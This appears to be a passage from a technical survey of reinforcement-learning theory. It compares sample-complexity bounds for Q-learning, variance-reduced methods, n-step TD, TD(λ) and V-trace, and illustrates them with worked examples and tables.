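A single matrix is enough to bound underestimates. The maximum is at least the estimate for an optimal action, so the value passed on from a state can be too low by no more than that estimate is. Lee therefore compares the negative errors with a system that always uses one optimal policy, choosing the one with the fastest decay if there are several. However, an overestimate of any action can become the maximum, so the bound for positive errors has to allow the matrices of all policies in any order. The relevant rate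 is their joint spectral radius, the highest long-run growth rate that any sequence of them can produce.

Lee's example has one state and two actions with zero reward, γ = 0.9, and visit probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The guaranteed factor per step is 1 − 0.09α for negative errors and 1 − 0.01α for positive ones. The second equals 1 − αp_min/H, the factor from the maximum-norm contraction.

The slower factor does occur, for example when the error starts at −20 for the common action and +1 for the rare one, with α = 0.05 and no noise. The rare action's estimate is always larger, so it serves as the target for both actions. The negative error is gone after 69 steps, while the positive error takes 1,386 steps to halve.

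Lee compares two upper bounds, though, and in general the actual errors need not differ in the same way. The two rates also differ only if some pairs are visited more often than others. If all pairs are equally likely, every row of every matrix sums to 1 − αp_min/H, and both rates equal that sum. In the two-state example, both are 1 − 0.025α.

The overestimation in Li and colleagues' example arises even when the learner updates all entries equally often. In Lee's theorem, overestimation of this kind can appear only in the noise floor, where the positive bound is 19 times the negative one when visits are equal and γ = 0.9. Lee assumes independent observations but expects the method to extend to trajectories.

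Peng's lower envelope relies on a similar comparison with a fixed optimal policy. Starting from zero with nonnegative rewards puts all the initial error on the negative side, where this comparison works. Peng leaves open the case of other starting tables.

### Variance reduction

A change to the algorithm can remove the extra power of H. Variance-reduced Q-learning keeps a reference table Q̄ and an estimate T̃(Q̄) of its Bellman update, which it computes by averaging over a batch of transitions. At the visited pair, the new target is

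T̂_k(Q_k) − T̂_k(Q̄) + T̃(Q̄),

where T̂_k is the Bellman operator with the observed next state in place of the expectation. The first two terms use the same random next state, so their noise nearly cancels when Q_k is close to Q̄.

If both tables equal Q* in the two-state example, the ordinary target still fluctuates by ±0.225, but the new one does not fluctuate. The only remaining error is in the batch average, and it is about 0.007 with 4,000 transitions, which give each pair about 1,000 samples. The algorithm then replaces the reference table with the improved one and repeats. The number of rounds grows only as log(H²/ε).

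The step size no longer has to shrink with ε. It can be of order 1/H², or 1/t_mix if that is smaller, and *Sample Complexity of Asynchronous Q-Learning* proves a sample complexity of

H³/(p_min min(1, ε²)) + H·t_mix/p_min,

up to logarithms. This comes to about 4,000 + 40 in the example at ε = 1, compared with 40,000 for plain Q-learning.

A minimax lower bound gives the number of samples that even the best method needs on its hardest problem. Azar and colleagues showed in 2013 that this number is of order SA·H³/ε² when a simulator is available. If a trajectory visits all state-action pairs equally often, 1/p_min equals SA, and variance-reduced Q-learning matches this order for ε below both 1 and H/√t_mix. Plain Q-learning needs more samples by a factor of H.

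Estimating the transition probabilities and solving the resulting MDP also reaches the minimax order, but it can require storing S²A numbers instead of SA. According to the 2026 monograph by Chen and colleagues, such model-based methods are optimal even when data are scarce. It is still not known whether a method that stores no model can be optimal in every regime while keeping its memory advantage.

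### Mean-square and high-probability guarantees

In the table of orders, the Lyapunov result bounds the mean-square error, while the other four results bound the error with high probability. For Q-learning, converting a high-probability bound into a mean-square bound adds only a logarithmic factor, because the error never exceeds H.

Markov's inequality converts a root-mean-square bound into a high-probability bound, but the conversion requires many more samples. A root-mean-square error of 0.1 guarantees an error below 1 with 99% probability, and reaching 0.1 takes more than 100 times as many samples as reaching 1. The next table gives the number of steps that each theorem requires, with its own constants, for an error below 1 with 99% probability. The second column is for a thousand equally likely, independent pairs with the same γ and ‖Q*‖.

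| Theorem | Two-state example | 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, with Markov's inequality | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 8.6 × 10²² |
| Qu and Wierman | 3.6 × 10¹¹ | 4.7 × 10¹⁶ |
| Peng | 8.7 × 10¹¹ | 6.2 × 10¹⁴ |

For four state-action pairs, Peng's theorem requires more steps than Qu and Wierman's because its constants are larger, even though its powers of H and 1/p_min are better. For a thousand pairs, it requires 75 times fewer. The comparison with the Lyapunov bound also depends on the kind of guarantee. For a root-mean-square error of 1 in the two-state example, Peng's theorem, once converted to a root-mean-square guarantee, gives about 2.0 × 10¹² steps, three times fewer than the Lyapunov theorem's 6.3 × 10¹². All these numbers are far above the thousand or so steps that Q-learning needs.

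The gap widens quickly as the failure probability δ gets stricter. Lowering δ from 1% to one in a million multiplies Peng's number by 2.3 in the two-state example. The same change multiplies the Lyapunov bound by more than 10,000 when Markov's inequality is used.

The simple conversion fails for recursions whose estimates have no fixed bound. Suppose a recursion updates a single number with step size α = 0.5, and its random target is 8 times the current estimate with probability 0.1 and zero otherwise. The average target is 0.8 times the estimate, so the averaged operator contracts towards 0. Each step multiplies the estimate by 4.5 with probability 0.1 and by 0.5 otherwise.

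After 100 steps, the estimate is smaller than at the start, except with a probability of about one in a billion. But its mean square grows by a factor of 2.25 per step, to about 10³⁵ times its starting value, because of extremely rare runs of large targets. With a step size below about 0.07, the mean square shrinks too. For such recursions, mean-square bounds and concentration bounds don't follow easily from each other, so concentration needs its own theory. *Concentration of General Stochastic Approximation Under Heavy-Tailed Markovian Noise* is a recent contribution to that theory.

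## What do the bounds say about n-step TD, TD(λ) and bootstrapping?

The maximum in Q-learning's target increases the number of samples it needs by a power of the horizon. TD learning evaluates a fixed policy, so its update has no maximum and is linear in the table of value estimates. Its user must choose how many observed rewards to add up before relying on a current estimate. TD(0) uses one reward and bootstraps from the next state. A Monte Carlo method averages complete observed returns and does not bootstrap. Intermediate methods have often done best in experiments, and Sutton (1999), in *Open Theoretical Questions in Reinforcement Learning*, posed the efficiency of bootstrapping as an open problem. Chen and colleagues present their bounds for two intermediate methods, n-step TD and TD(λ), as progress on this problem.

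### Longer targets and eligibility traces

After a visit to S_k, n-step TD waits until it has seen n rewards and then makes the change

V(S_k) ← V(S_k) + α [ R_k + γR_{k+1} + … + γ^(n−1) R_{k+n−1} + γⁿV(S_{k+n}) − V(S_k) ].

TD(0) is n-step TD with n = 1. The n-step target gives the current estimate a weight of γⁿ. For γ = 0.9, this weight is 0.9 at n = 1, 0.28 at n = 12 and 0.005 at n = 50.

TD(λ) mixes targets of all lengths, giving the n-step target the weight (1−λ)λ^(n−1) for some λ between 0 and 1. It does this without waiting. Each state has an eligibility trace z(s), a number that records how recently and how often the learner visited it. At every step the learner multiplies all traces by γλ, adds 1 to the trace of the current state, computes one temporal difference D_k = R_k + γV(S_{k+1}) − V(S_k), and changes every entry:

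V(s) ← V(s) + α z_k(s) D_k.

Setting λ = 0 gives TD(0), and λ = 1 corresponds to Monte Carlo.

In the two-state example, the three transitions used earlier for Q-learning give the following updates when all values start at zero, with α = 0.5 and λ = 0.5 (so γλ = 0.45).

| Transition | Reward | Traces (state 1, state 2) | Temporal difference | V(1) | V(2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
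| 2 → 1 | 0.5 | 0.45, 1 | 0.95 | 0.714 | 0.475 |
| 1 → 2 | 0 | 1.2025, 0.45 | −0.286 | 0.542 | 0.411 |

In the second row, state 1 receives 45% of the correction made in state 2, because the learner came from there.

The traces reproduce the mixture of n-step targets only approximately, because the table changes while later rewards are arriving. A variant called true online TD(λ) removes the discrepancy, and *An Empirical Evaluation of True Online TD(λ)* (2015) recommends it as the first choice among general-purpose TD methods. The bounds below are for ordinary TD(λ).

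### Row sums and column sums

Both algorithms are on-policy here, which lets the Lyapunov proof use the squared Euclidean error and skip the smoothing of the maximum norm.

Let P be the transition matrix of the states under the policy, d(s) the long-run probability of state s, and N the diagonal matrix of these probabilities. For n-step TD, the averaged operator is F̄(V) = GV plus a constant vector, with

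G = I − N + γⁿNPⁿ.

All entries of G are nonnegative. Each row of Pⁿ sums to 1, so row s of G sums to 1 − d(s)(1−γⁿ). Column s sums to 1 − d(s) plus γⁿ times the probability that a stationary chain is in s after n steps. That probability is d(s), so column s has the same sum as row s.

For the A–B chain with γ = 0.9 and n = 1, the matrix is as follows.

| | A | B | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8575 | 0.0675 | 0.925 |
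| B | 0.0675 | 0.9075 | 0.975 |
| Column sum | 0.925 | 0.975 | |

The largest row sum of a nonnegative matrix is the factor by which it can stretch a vector in the maximum norm. The largest column sum does the same for the norm that adds up absolute entries. An interpolation inequality covers the p-norms in between:

‖G‖_p ≤ (largest column sum)^(1/p) · (largest row sum)^(1−1/p).

Both sums are at most β = 1 − p_min(1−γⁿ), where p_min is now the smallest state probability. The operator is therefore a contraction with factor β in every p-norm, including the Euclidean norm.

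Column sums can exceed 1 when the update weights do not match the policy's visit frequencies. In the earlier example where the squared Euclidean error rose, two states both led to state 1 and the learner updated them equally. The first column of γP sums to 1.8. Off-policy learning can produce the same mismatch on a trajectory, because the behavior policy's stationary distribution is generally not stationary under the target policy.

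With a Euclidean contraction, the noise constant φ₃ does not grow like 1/(1−β), which removes one such factor from the sample count.

### Which n minimizes the bound?

The general theorem applies with A = 4 and B = H. If α(t_α + n) is at most (1−β)/3648, where t_α is the mixing time of the state chain, then for every k ≥ t_α + n

E‖V_k − V^π‖₂² ≤ c₁(1 − (1−β)α)^(k − t_α − n) + 228(4‖V^π‖₂ + H)² α(t_α + n)/(1−β),

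with c₁ = (‖V₀ − V^π‖₂ + ‖V₀‖₂ + H/4)². The n appears beside the mixing time because each update uses a window of n transitions, and two windows have to be that much further apart before they are nearly independent.

At a fixed step size, a larger n makes the first term decay faster but raises the noise term, which grows like n/(1−γⁿ). Choosing α so that each term contributes ε²/2 gives

k ≈ 456(4‖V^π‖₂ + H)² (t_α + n) log(2c₁/ε²) / [ε² p_min² (1−γⁿ)²].

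Since ‖V^π‖₂ can be as large as √S·H for S states, TD(0) needs on the order of SH⁴/(p_min²ε²) samples, compared with H⁵/(p_min³ε²) for the maximum-norm route. The saving is a factor of H when visits are even, because p_min then equals 1/S, and more when they are uneven. (The corollaries printed in the two versions of the paper do not quite match their theorems. The preprint has √S where the theorem implies S, and the journal version omits S and has two extra powers of H.)

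Chen and colleagues treat the mixing time as a constant and study the remaining factor n/(1−γⁿ)². For γ = 0.9 it has these values.

| n | n/(1−γⁿ)² |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 55.4 |
| 5 | 29.8 |
| 12 | 23.3 |
| 25 | 29.0 |
| 50 | 50.5 |
| 100 | 100 |

Setting the derivative to zero gives eˣ = 1 + 2x with x = n log(1/γ), so the factor is smallest near n = 1.26/log(1/γ), which is 12 here. Chen and colleagues estimate the best n as the integer closest to 1/log(1/γ), which is 9 here and gives a factor only 3% above the smallest. Both versions print the rule as the minimum of 1 and that integer, but this is a mistake for the maximum, since the minimum would never be more than one step.

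One-step TD has a factor of H², and choosing the best n reduces it to about 2.5H, so the improvement grows with the horizon. For γ = 0.99, the factor falls from 10,000 at n = 1 to 244 at n = 125.

When the mixing time is included, the full factor is (t_α + n)/(1−γⁿ)². If t_α is 100 and γ = 0.9, the best n rises from 12 to about 32, because a long window adds relatively little to the 100-step lookback already required in the proof.

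In the two-state example under the coin-flipping policy, the theorem requires about 1.7 billion updates for a root-mean-square error of 1 at n = 1, and about 220 million at n = 12.

### Truncating the trace

TD(λ) does not fit the recursion directly, because its update at step k depends, through the trace, on every state since the start. If Y_k contains that whole history, the set of values it can take grows with k, and the operator F changes at every step. Including the trace in Y_k instead makes the data a Markov chain, but the trace can take infinitely many values, and the theorem requires a chain with finitely many states.

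The influence of old visits fades geometrically, so the proof drops visits more than τ steps old. The shortened data (S_{k−τ}, …, S_k, A_k, S_{k+1}) form a finite Markov chain. For any table V, the truncation changes F by at most

(γλ)^(τ+1) (1 + 2‖V‖₂)/(1−γλ)

in the Euclidean norm. Chen and colleagues take the smallest τ for which (γλ)^(τ+1) ≤ α. The step size multiplies this error once more, so its effect on the table is of order α², like the other small terms in the proof. For λ = 0.9, γ = 0.9 and α = 10⁻⁶, the proof keeps 65 past steps. The algorithm still uses the full trace.

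The row and column argument works again and gives the contraction factor

β = 1 − p_min(1−γ)(1 − (γλ)^(τ+1))/(1−γλ).

For a small enough step size and every k ≥ t_α + 2τ + 1, the theorem states

E‖V_k − V^π‖₂² ≤ c₁(1 − (1−β)α)^(k − t_α − 2τ − 1) + 114(4‖V^π‖₂ + 1)² α(t_α + τ + 1)/[(1−γλ)²(1−β)],

where c₁ has the same form as before with 1 in place of H/4.

At a fixed step size, this bound has the expected trade-off. Raising λ increases 1−β, so the starting error shrinks faster, but it also increases the noise term. The preprint concludes that this addresses Sutton's problem.

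### The trade-off disappears after tuning

A fixed step size is an unfair basis for comparison, because a method with more noise can use smaller steps. Suppose the user chooses α to reach accuracy ε. Ignoring the tiny term (γλ)^(τ+1), the product (1−β)(1−γλ) equals p_min(1−γ), which does not contain λ. The number of steps is then

k ≈ 228(4‖V^π‖₂ + 1)² (t_α + τ + 1) log(2c₁/ε²) / [ε² p_min² (1−γ)²].

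Every factor of 1−γλ has cancelled, and λ remains only in τ.

The next table shows the cancellation for γ = 0.9. The decay factor is (1−γ)/(1−γλ), and the noise factor is 1/((1−γλ)(1−γ)). Both factors omit p_min, α and the window length.

| λ | Decay factor | Noise factor | Noise ÷ decay | τ at α = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 18 | 100 | 17 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 53 | 100 | 65 |
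| 0.99 | 0.92 | 92 | 100 | 119 |

Since τ grows with λ, the tuned bound is smallest at λ = 0, which is TD(0), rather than at an intermediate value. This result comes from the truncation, which is a proof technique.

The two bounds are therefore smallest at different amounts of bootstrapping. For γ = 0.9, the n-step bound is smallest at 12 steps and the TD(λ) bound at one step. They differ because the proofs bound the noise differently. For any n, an n-step target lies between 0 and H if the table's values do, so the noise constant does not grow with n. The TD(λ) proof multiplies the largest possible temporal difference by the largest possible total trace, 1/(1−γλ), so its noise constant grows with λ.

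Chen and colleagues' theorem for V-trace, an off-policy version of n-step TD, gives a different dependence on n. In the special case of on-policy learning, the factor that depends on n is n/(1−γⁿ). This is smallest at n = 1, so that is the best choice if the mixing time is again left out.

### What the errors do in the two-state example

For small step sizes, we can calculate the long-run error of n-step TD in the two-state example directly. Over a long run, an n-step learner in effect applies each temporal difference to the states visited in the last n steps, with weights 1, γ, γ² and so on. This is a trace with λ = 1, cut off after n steps. The table compares these errors with the bound's factor for this chain, where t_α is 1.

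| n | Slowest decay per step | Long-run mean-square error | Error ÷ decay | Bound's factor (1 + n)/(1−γⁿ)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05α | 0.93α | 18.6 | 200 |
| 12 | 0.36α | 6.5α | 18.0 | 25 |
| 100 | 0.50α | 8.9α | 17.8 | 101 |

The number of steps needed to reach a small error is roughly proportional to the fourth column, which varies by less than 5%. The bound, however, predicts an eightfold advantage for n = 12 over n = 1. The same calculation for TD(λ) also gives differences below 5% over the whole range of λ.

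The choice of n matters more when noise does not limit the step size, for example early in learning. With α = 0.5, the slowest-decaying part of the expected error halves in about 27 updates for n = 1 and in about 4 for n = 12, after an initial wait of 12 steps. This may partly explain why intermediate values of n do well in experiments, which often measure error after short runs.

A difference between two upper bounds can come from the algorithms or from the proofs. In the journal version, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their n minimizes an upper bound and that calling it optimal would require a matching lower bound.

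### One-step TD already has the best rate

In September 2026, Peng (2026), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Rates for Asynchronous TD Learning with Markovian Data*, proved that plain TD(0) on a single trajectory reaches a maximum-norm error of ε, for ε ≤ 1, with high probability after

H³/(p_min ε²) + h*

steps, up to logarithms. Here h* is the hitting time of the reversed chain of states. The Lyapunov bound gets down to H³ only with n near the horizon, whereas Peng's theorem gives H³ at n = 1.

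The table lists the on-policy results, with values for the two-state example at ε = 1, leaving out constants and logarithms. The third row is the Q-learning theorem of Li, Cai and colleagues, which covers TD(0) when each state has only one action. The fourth row is the variance-reduced method from *Sample Complexity of Asynchronous Q-Learning*, also with one action per state.

| Result | Order | Two-state example |
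|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, n = 1 | SH⁴(t_α + 1)/(p_min²ε²) | 160,000 |
| Chen and colleagues, n = 12 | SH²(t_α + n)/(p_min²(1−γⁿ)²ε²) | 20,200 |
| Q-learning theorem with one action | H⁴/(p_min ε²) + H·t_mix/p_min | 20,000 + 20 |
| Variance-reduced TD | H³/(p_min ε²) + H·t_mix/p_min | 2,000 + 20 |
| Peng, plain TD(0) | H³/(p_min ε²) + h* | 2,000 + 2 |

The theorems' constants also show that ranking algorithms by their upper bounds is unreliable. In the two-state example, the Lyapunov theorem with Markov's inequality guarantees an error below 1 with 99% probability after 3.3 × 10¹¹ updates at n = 1 and 4.2 × 10¹⁰ at n = 12. Peng's theorem gives the same guarantee for the same n = 1 algorithm after 1.5 × 10¹⁰ updates.

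Peng also proved a lower bound of the same order for every method that uses the trajectory, including n-step TD and TD(λ) with any parameters. It applies to classes of problems with a horizon of at least 64, a minimum state probability of at least p, and hitting times of up to h, where h must be at least 8H/p for on-policy learning. For small failure probabilities δ, any method that works on the whole class needs at least

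(1/18,432) (H³/(pε²) + h) log(1/(2δ))

steps.

The hard problems have one common state and two rare states, and each rare state has long-run probability p. Only state 1, which is rare, gives a reward, and the chain switches between the two rare states with a small probability θ. Changing θ from 1/(4H) by 16ε/H² changes the value of state 1 by more than 2ε. But each visit to a rare state gives only on the order of ε²/H³ of information about θ, so the learner needs on the order of H³/ε² such visits. The h term arises, as in Peng's lower bound for Q-learning, because the trajectory may never visit the rare states.

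On these classes, no choice of n or λ can improve on TD(0)'s worst case by more than constant and logarithmic factors. One method can still be much better than another on a particular problem.

### Reading the noise backward

Peng's proof starts from an exact expression for the final error. It is the remaining starting error plus a sum over all steps of

α × (weight) × D_k,

where D_k is now the temporal difference computed with the true values V^π. The weight is the share of the correction at step k that still affects a chosen entry at the end. Given the past, D_k has mean zero. But the weight depends on the transitions after step k, because later updates overwrite some of the correction and spread some of it to other entries. The next state S_{k+1} affects both D_k and those later transitions, so their product can have a nonzero mean.

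Reading the trajectory from its end to its start solves this problem, because each weight is then known before the transition it multiplies. However, D_k no longer has mean zero, because the state that followed it is also known. In the version of the two-state example where the state changes on one step in twenty, D_k in state 1 averages zero over both possible next states, but it averages −1.125 if the next state was 2 and +0.059 if the next state was 1.

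A Poisson equation for the reversed chain removes this mean. For each state i, Peng defines U_i(x) as the expected temporal difference at the last visit to i before the chain reached x, with U_i(i) = 0. It satisfies

U_i(x) − Σ_y P*(x, y)U_i(y) = P*(x, i) · (average of D on a move from i to x),

where P* is the transition matrix of the reversed chain. In the example, U₁(2) is −1.125, because the last visit to state 1 must have ended with a move to state 2.

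The combination

1{S_k = i}D_k − U_i(S_{k+1}) + U_i(S_k)

then has mean zero given everything that happened later. The added U terms nearly cancel over the trajectory, and what remains of them is at most 2αH².

The size of U keeps the mixing time out of the noise term. U_i(x) is an average of single temporal differences, so it stays within their range, whose width is at most H. In the example, it would still be one temporal difference if the chain had spent a thousand steps in state 2. The forward Poisson solutions described earlier, by contrast, add up noise over many steps and can be as large as a hitting time.

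The total noise is of order √α·H, up to logarithms. The Q-learning bound was √α·H^(3/2) because its proof added standard deviations along a path. With a fixed policy the errors combine linearly, so the proof can add variances instead, and their total is at most of order H². The step size α can therefore be of order ε²/H². The starting error takes about H/(αp_min) + h* steps to fade, by the same backward-moving particle argument that Peng uses for Q-learning. Substituting α gives about H³/(p_min ε²) + h* steps.

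Peng also analyzes step sizes that eventually shrink like log(k)/k and depend on H, S and p_min but not on ε. With these step sizes, the error bound holds with high probability at all later steps simultaneously. Another version estimates p_min from visit counts and starts a new period with a new step size each time the run doubles in length. Adding a second table, updated from the same transitions, makes it possible to estimate the variance of the return as well as its mean. On the order of H⁵/(p_min ε²) + h* steps are enough for this.

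### When bootstrapping helps

Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh had studied the bias–variance question in 2000, in *Bias-Variance Error Bounds for Temporal Difference Updates*. They analyzed phased TD, in which each round draws a batch of fresh trajectories from every state and replaces each state's estimate with the average of its n-step targets. The largest error after a round is at most γⁿ times the largest error before it, plus a sampling error that grows with n. Long targets are therefore useful at first, when the estimates are badly wrong, and short ones later, when sampling noise dominates. From these bounds, Kearns and Singh derived schedules that shorten the targets as learning proceeds, which they predicted would beat any fixed n or λ.

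Chen and colleagues say this work partly justifies intermediate values of λ. Phased TD avoids the uneven visits and dependent samples of a single trajectory. Its recommended schedules also come from minimizing upper bounds.

In *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, Cheikhi and Russo (2023) found the exact ratio of TD's mean-square error to Monte Carlo's on the same data, in the limit of large samples. They define the coupling coefficient of two states s and s′ as the fraction of trajectories reaching s′ that pass through s first. Averaging this coefficient over a suitable distribution of the states that can follow s gives the inverse trajectory pooling coefficient, which equals the limiting error ratio.

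Suppose ten equally common starting states all lead to one junction, and all the randomness in the rewards comes after it. Monte Carlo estimates each starting state's value using only the tenth of the trajectories that begin there. TD estimates the junction's value from all the trajectories and uses that estimate for every starting state, so its mean-square error is one tenth as large. If each starting state has its own separate path, TD has no other trajectories to pool, and the two methods do equally well. The benefit of bootstrapping therefore depends on how trajectories merge, which neither H nor p_min measures.

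Cheikhi and Russo also showed that TD can be far better at estimating the difference between two states' values if trajectories from the two states soon meet. They do in the two-state example, because the next state does not depend on the current one. If the learner averages its tables over a long run of K steps, the standard deviation of the estimated average value is 4.1/√K for every n. For the difference V(1) − V(2), it is 0.82/√K at n = 1 and 1.89/√K for very large n, so the mean-square error is more than five times as large without bootstrapping. This effect is hard to see in the overall error, which comes mostly from the error in the average value, but it matters to a learner that chooses actions by comparing states.

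*The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* (2024) extends the comparison to very small probabilities, but notes that there is still no comprehensive theory of when TD beats Monte Carlo. Suppose an event requires six successive moves, each with probability 1/10, and any failure ends the attempt. The probability of the event from the start is then one in a million. TD can estimate the probability of each move separately if the data include enough visits to every stage. With 1,000 observed transitions from each of the six stages, TD's estimate of the event's probability has a relative error of about 23%. Monte Carlo needs nearly 19 million attempts from the start for the same accuracy.

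## What do the bounds say about V-trace and off-policy evaluation?

n-step TD needs data from the policy it evaluates. When another policy chose the actions, the learner can correct for the difference with importance ratios, but over several steps these ratios multiply and make the estimates very noisy. V-trace reduces the noise by truncating the ratios at two levels. One level determines which policy's value function the algorithm converges to, while the other affects only the speed and noise of learning.

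### Products of importance ratios

In an example with one state and two actions, the rewards are 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2, and γ = 0.9. The target policy takes the actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, so its value is 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9. The behavior policy takes each action with probability 0.5, so the importance ratios are 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for action 1 and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for action 2.

Under the behavior policy, the ratio averages exactly 1, and so does the product of the ratios over any number of steps, so reweighting gives the right answer on average. But the product is rarely near 1, and later rewards usually get almost no weight and occasionally an enormous one. Over ten steps, the product's median is 0.006, while its largest value, which occurs once in 1,024 windows, is 357. Only 5.5% of ten-step windows have a product above 1, and they account for 93% of the average. The mean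 square of the product is 1.64ⁿ after n steps, or 141 at n = 10 and about 20,000 at n = 20.

### The V-trace update

*IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) introduced V-trace for a distributed agent of the same name, in which many machines called actors run copies of the policy and send their trajectories to a central learner. By the time the learner uses a trajectory, its policy may be several updates ahead of the one that generated the data, so the learning is off-policy.

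V-trace replaces each importance ratio with two truncated versions. For the action at step i, c_i is the smaller of the ratio and a level c̄, and ρ_i is the smaller of the ratio and a level ρ̄. After observing n transitions from S_k, the learner makes the change

V(S_k) ← V(S_k) + α Σ_{i=k}^{k+n−1} γ^(i−k) (c_k c_{k+1} … c_{i−1}) ρ_i D_i,

where D_i is the temporal difference at step i, computed from the current table. Each D_i is multiplied by a single ρ but by a whole product of c's. If the two policies are the same and both levels are at least 1, every c and ρ equals 1 and the update is n-step TD.

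Chen and colleagues assume ρ̄ ≥ c̄ ≥ 1 and derive the averaged operator. Let m_ρ(s) and m_c(s) be the averages of the truncated ratios in state s under the behavior policy π_b. They are at most 1, because truncation can only lower an average that would otherwise be 1. Then

F̄(V) = V + N (I + B + … + B^(n−1)) J ( T^(π_ρ̄) V − V ).

Here N is the diagonal matrix of long-run state probabilities under π_b, and J is the diagonal matrix of the m_ρ(s). The entries of B are B(s, s′) = γ Σ_a π_b(a | s) c(s, a) P(s′ | s, a), and T^(π_ρ̄) is the evaluation operator of the policy

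π_ρ̄(a | s) = min(ρ̄π_b(a | s), π(a | s)) / m_ρ(s).

The condition ρ̄ ≥ c̄ makes every entry of the matrix that multiplies V nonnegative. Its rows sum to at most

β = 1 − p_min (1−γ) m_ρ (1 + γm_c + … + (γm_c)^(n−1)),

where m_ρ and m_c now stand for the smallest values over all states. F̄ is therefore a contraction in the maximum norm with factor β. On-policy, both averages are 1 and β is the n-step TD factor 1 − p_min(1−γⁿ). Truncation lowers the averages, which moves β closer to 1.

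### The value of a different policy

The last bracket in F̄ is zero when V is the value function of π_ρ̄, so that value function is the fixed point for every n and c̄. The fixed point equals V^π only if ρ̄ truncates none of the ratios.

In the one-state example with ρ̄ = 1, the two minima are min(0.5, 0.9) = 0.5 and min(0.5, 0.1) = 0.1. Dividing by their sum gives π_ρ̄ = (0.833, 0.167), whose value is 8.33. The true value is 9, and no amount of data removes the error of 0.67. Raising ρ̄ to 1.5 moves the limit to 8.82, and raising it to 1.8, the largest ratio, removes the error.

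The error can be much larger when the policies differ more. Suppose the target policy takes each of two actions half the time, and the behavior policy takes action 1 only 1% of the time. With ρ̄ = 1, π_ρ̄ takes action 1 about 2% of the time, and V-trace converges to 0.20 instead of 5. Removing the error requires ρ̄ to be at least 50.

### What truncating the products saves

The second level, c̄, does not affect the limit. It controls how much weight a single update can give to its temporal differences. Their weights add up to at most ρ̄η, where

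η = 1 + γc̄ + (γc̄)² + … + (γc̄)^(n−1).

If c̄ is below 1/γ, η stays bounded as n grows. At c̄ = 1/γ it equals n, and above 1/γ it grows exponentially in n. The next table shows this in the one-state example with ρ̄ = 1.8. The fourth column gives the factor these choices contribute to the theorem's sample count, excluding the mixing time. The last column gives the actual long-run error divided by the decay rate, as in the earlier comparison for n-step TD.

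| n and c̄ | η² | 1 − β | Bound's factor nη²/(1−β)³ | Error ÷ decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 1,000 | 1.6 |
| n = 10, c̄ = 1 | 42 | 0.22 | 42,000 | 2.0 |
| n = 10, c̄ = 1/γ | 100 | 0.24 | 70,000 | 2.2 |
| n = 10, c̄ = 1.8 | 40,000 | 0.65 | 1,400,000 | 8.7 |

With n = 10, leaving the ratios untruncated makes η² nearly a thousand times as large as it is at c̄ = 1. It also triples 1 − β, because the full ten-step return carries more information about distant rewards. The net penalty is a factor of 35 in the bound, but the actual penalty is a factor of about 4. Chen and colleagues conclude that c̄ should be below 1/γ, which is 1.11 here.

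This rule is safe but stricter than necessary. The bound multiplies the largest possible ratios together, whereas the variance of an update depends on their mean square. Without truncation, γ² times the mean square of the ratio is 0.81 × 1.64 = 1.33, so the variance grows like 1.33ⁿ rather than the 2.62ⁿ in the bound. With c̄ = 1.4, this product falls to 0.81, so the variance stays bounded as n grows, even though c̄ is above 1/γ.

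### The theorem

The theorem assumes that π_b gives positive probability to every action the target policy might take, and that the chain of states under π_b is irreducible and aperiodic. For a small enough constant step size and every k ≥ t_α + n, with S states,

E‖V_k − V^(π_ρ̄)‖² ≤ c₁(1 − (1−β)α/2)^(k − t_α − n) + 3648e log(S) (ρ̄+1)² η² (‖V^(π_ρ̄)‖ + 1)² α(t_α + n)/(1−β)²,

with c₁ = 3(‖V₀ − V^(π_ρ̄)‖ + ‖V₀‖ + 1)². The left-hand side measures the distance to the truncated policy's value function. Truncation error comes on top of it, and the theorem does not limit that error.

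Allowing each term ε²/2, as in the Q-learning calculation, gives

k ≈ 14,592e log(S) (ρ̄+1)² η² (‖V^(π_ρ̄)‖ + 1)² (t_α + n) log(2c₁/ε²) / [ε²(1−β)³].

If ρ̄ is the largest ratio and n = 1, this bound is of order ρ̄²H⁵/(p_min³ε²). It matches the Q-learning bound except for the factor ρ̄² and that p_min now refers to states. The published corollary covers only the case without truncation error. It sets ρ̄ to 1/min π_b(a | s), which is at least the number of actions A, so the factor ρ̄² is at least A².

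Lowering ρ̄ can either raise or lower the number of samples the bound requires. That number contains the factor (ρ̄+1)²/m_ρ³, because β depends on m_ρ. In the original one-state example, the factor is 18.5 at ρ̄ = 1 and 7.8 at ρ̄ = 1.8, so truncating at 1 worsens the bound and also makes the learner converge to the wrong value. If the behavior policy takes action 1 only 1% of the time, the factor is 30 at ρ̄ = 1 and 2,601 at ρ̄ = 50. Truncating at 1 then greatly reduces the required number of samples, but the learner converges to 0.20 instead of 5.

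For the two-state MDP used throughout, suppose the behavior policy chooses each action with probability 0.5 and the target policy takes the better action in each state with probability 0.9. With ρ̄ = 1.8 and value estimates initialized to zero, the theorem guarantees a root-mean-square error of at most 1 after the following numbers of updates.

| n and c̄ | Updates required |
|---|---|
| n = 1 | 1.3 × 10¹² |
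| n = 10, c̄ = 1 | 3.0 × 10¹³ |
| n = 10, c̄ = 1.8 | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ |

### How the theory compares with the IMPALA experiments

Espeholt and colleagues described separate roles for the two levels, with ρ̄ determining the value function that V-trace approaches and c̄ affecting the speed. They proved the claim about ρ̄ in the tabular case with infinite n, and also proved convergence with probability 1. The mean-square theorem extends the result to finite n and bounds each level's effect on convergence.

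They compared V-trace with three alternatives on five tasks in DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D game environments. The learner either used fresh trajectories or drew half of each batch from a buffer of old ones, which made the data more off-policy. One alternative made no correction. Another, one-step importance sampling, corrected the policy updates but not the value estimates.

On fresh data, one-step importance sampling performed about as well as V-trace. With a replay buffer, V-trace did best on four of the five tasks. On a laser-tag task, it scored 34.5, compared with 26.4 for one-step importance sampling and 2.8 for no correction. V-trace was also the only method that improved on every task when the buffer was added.

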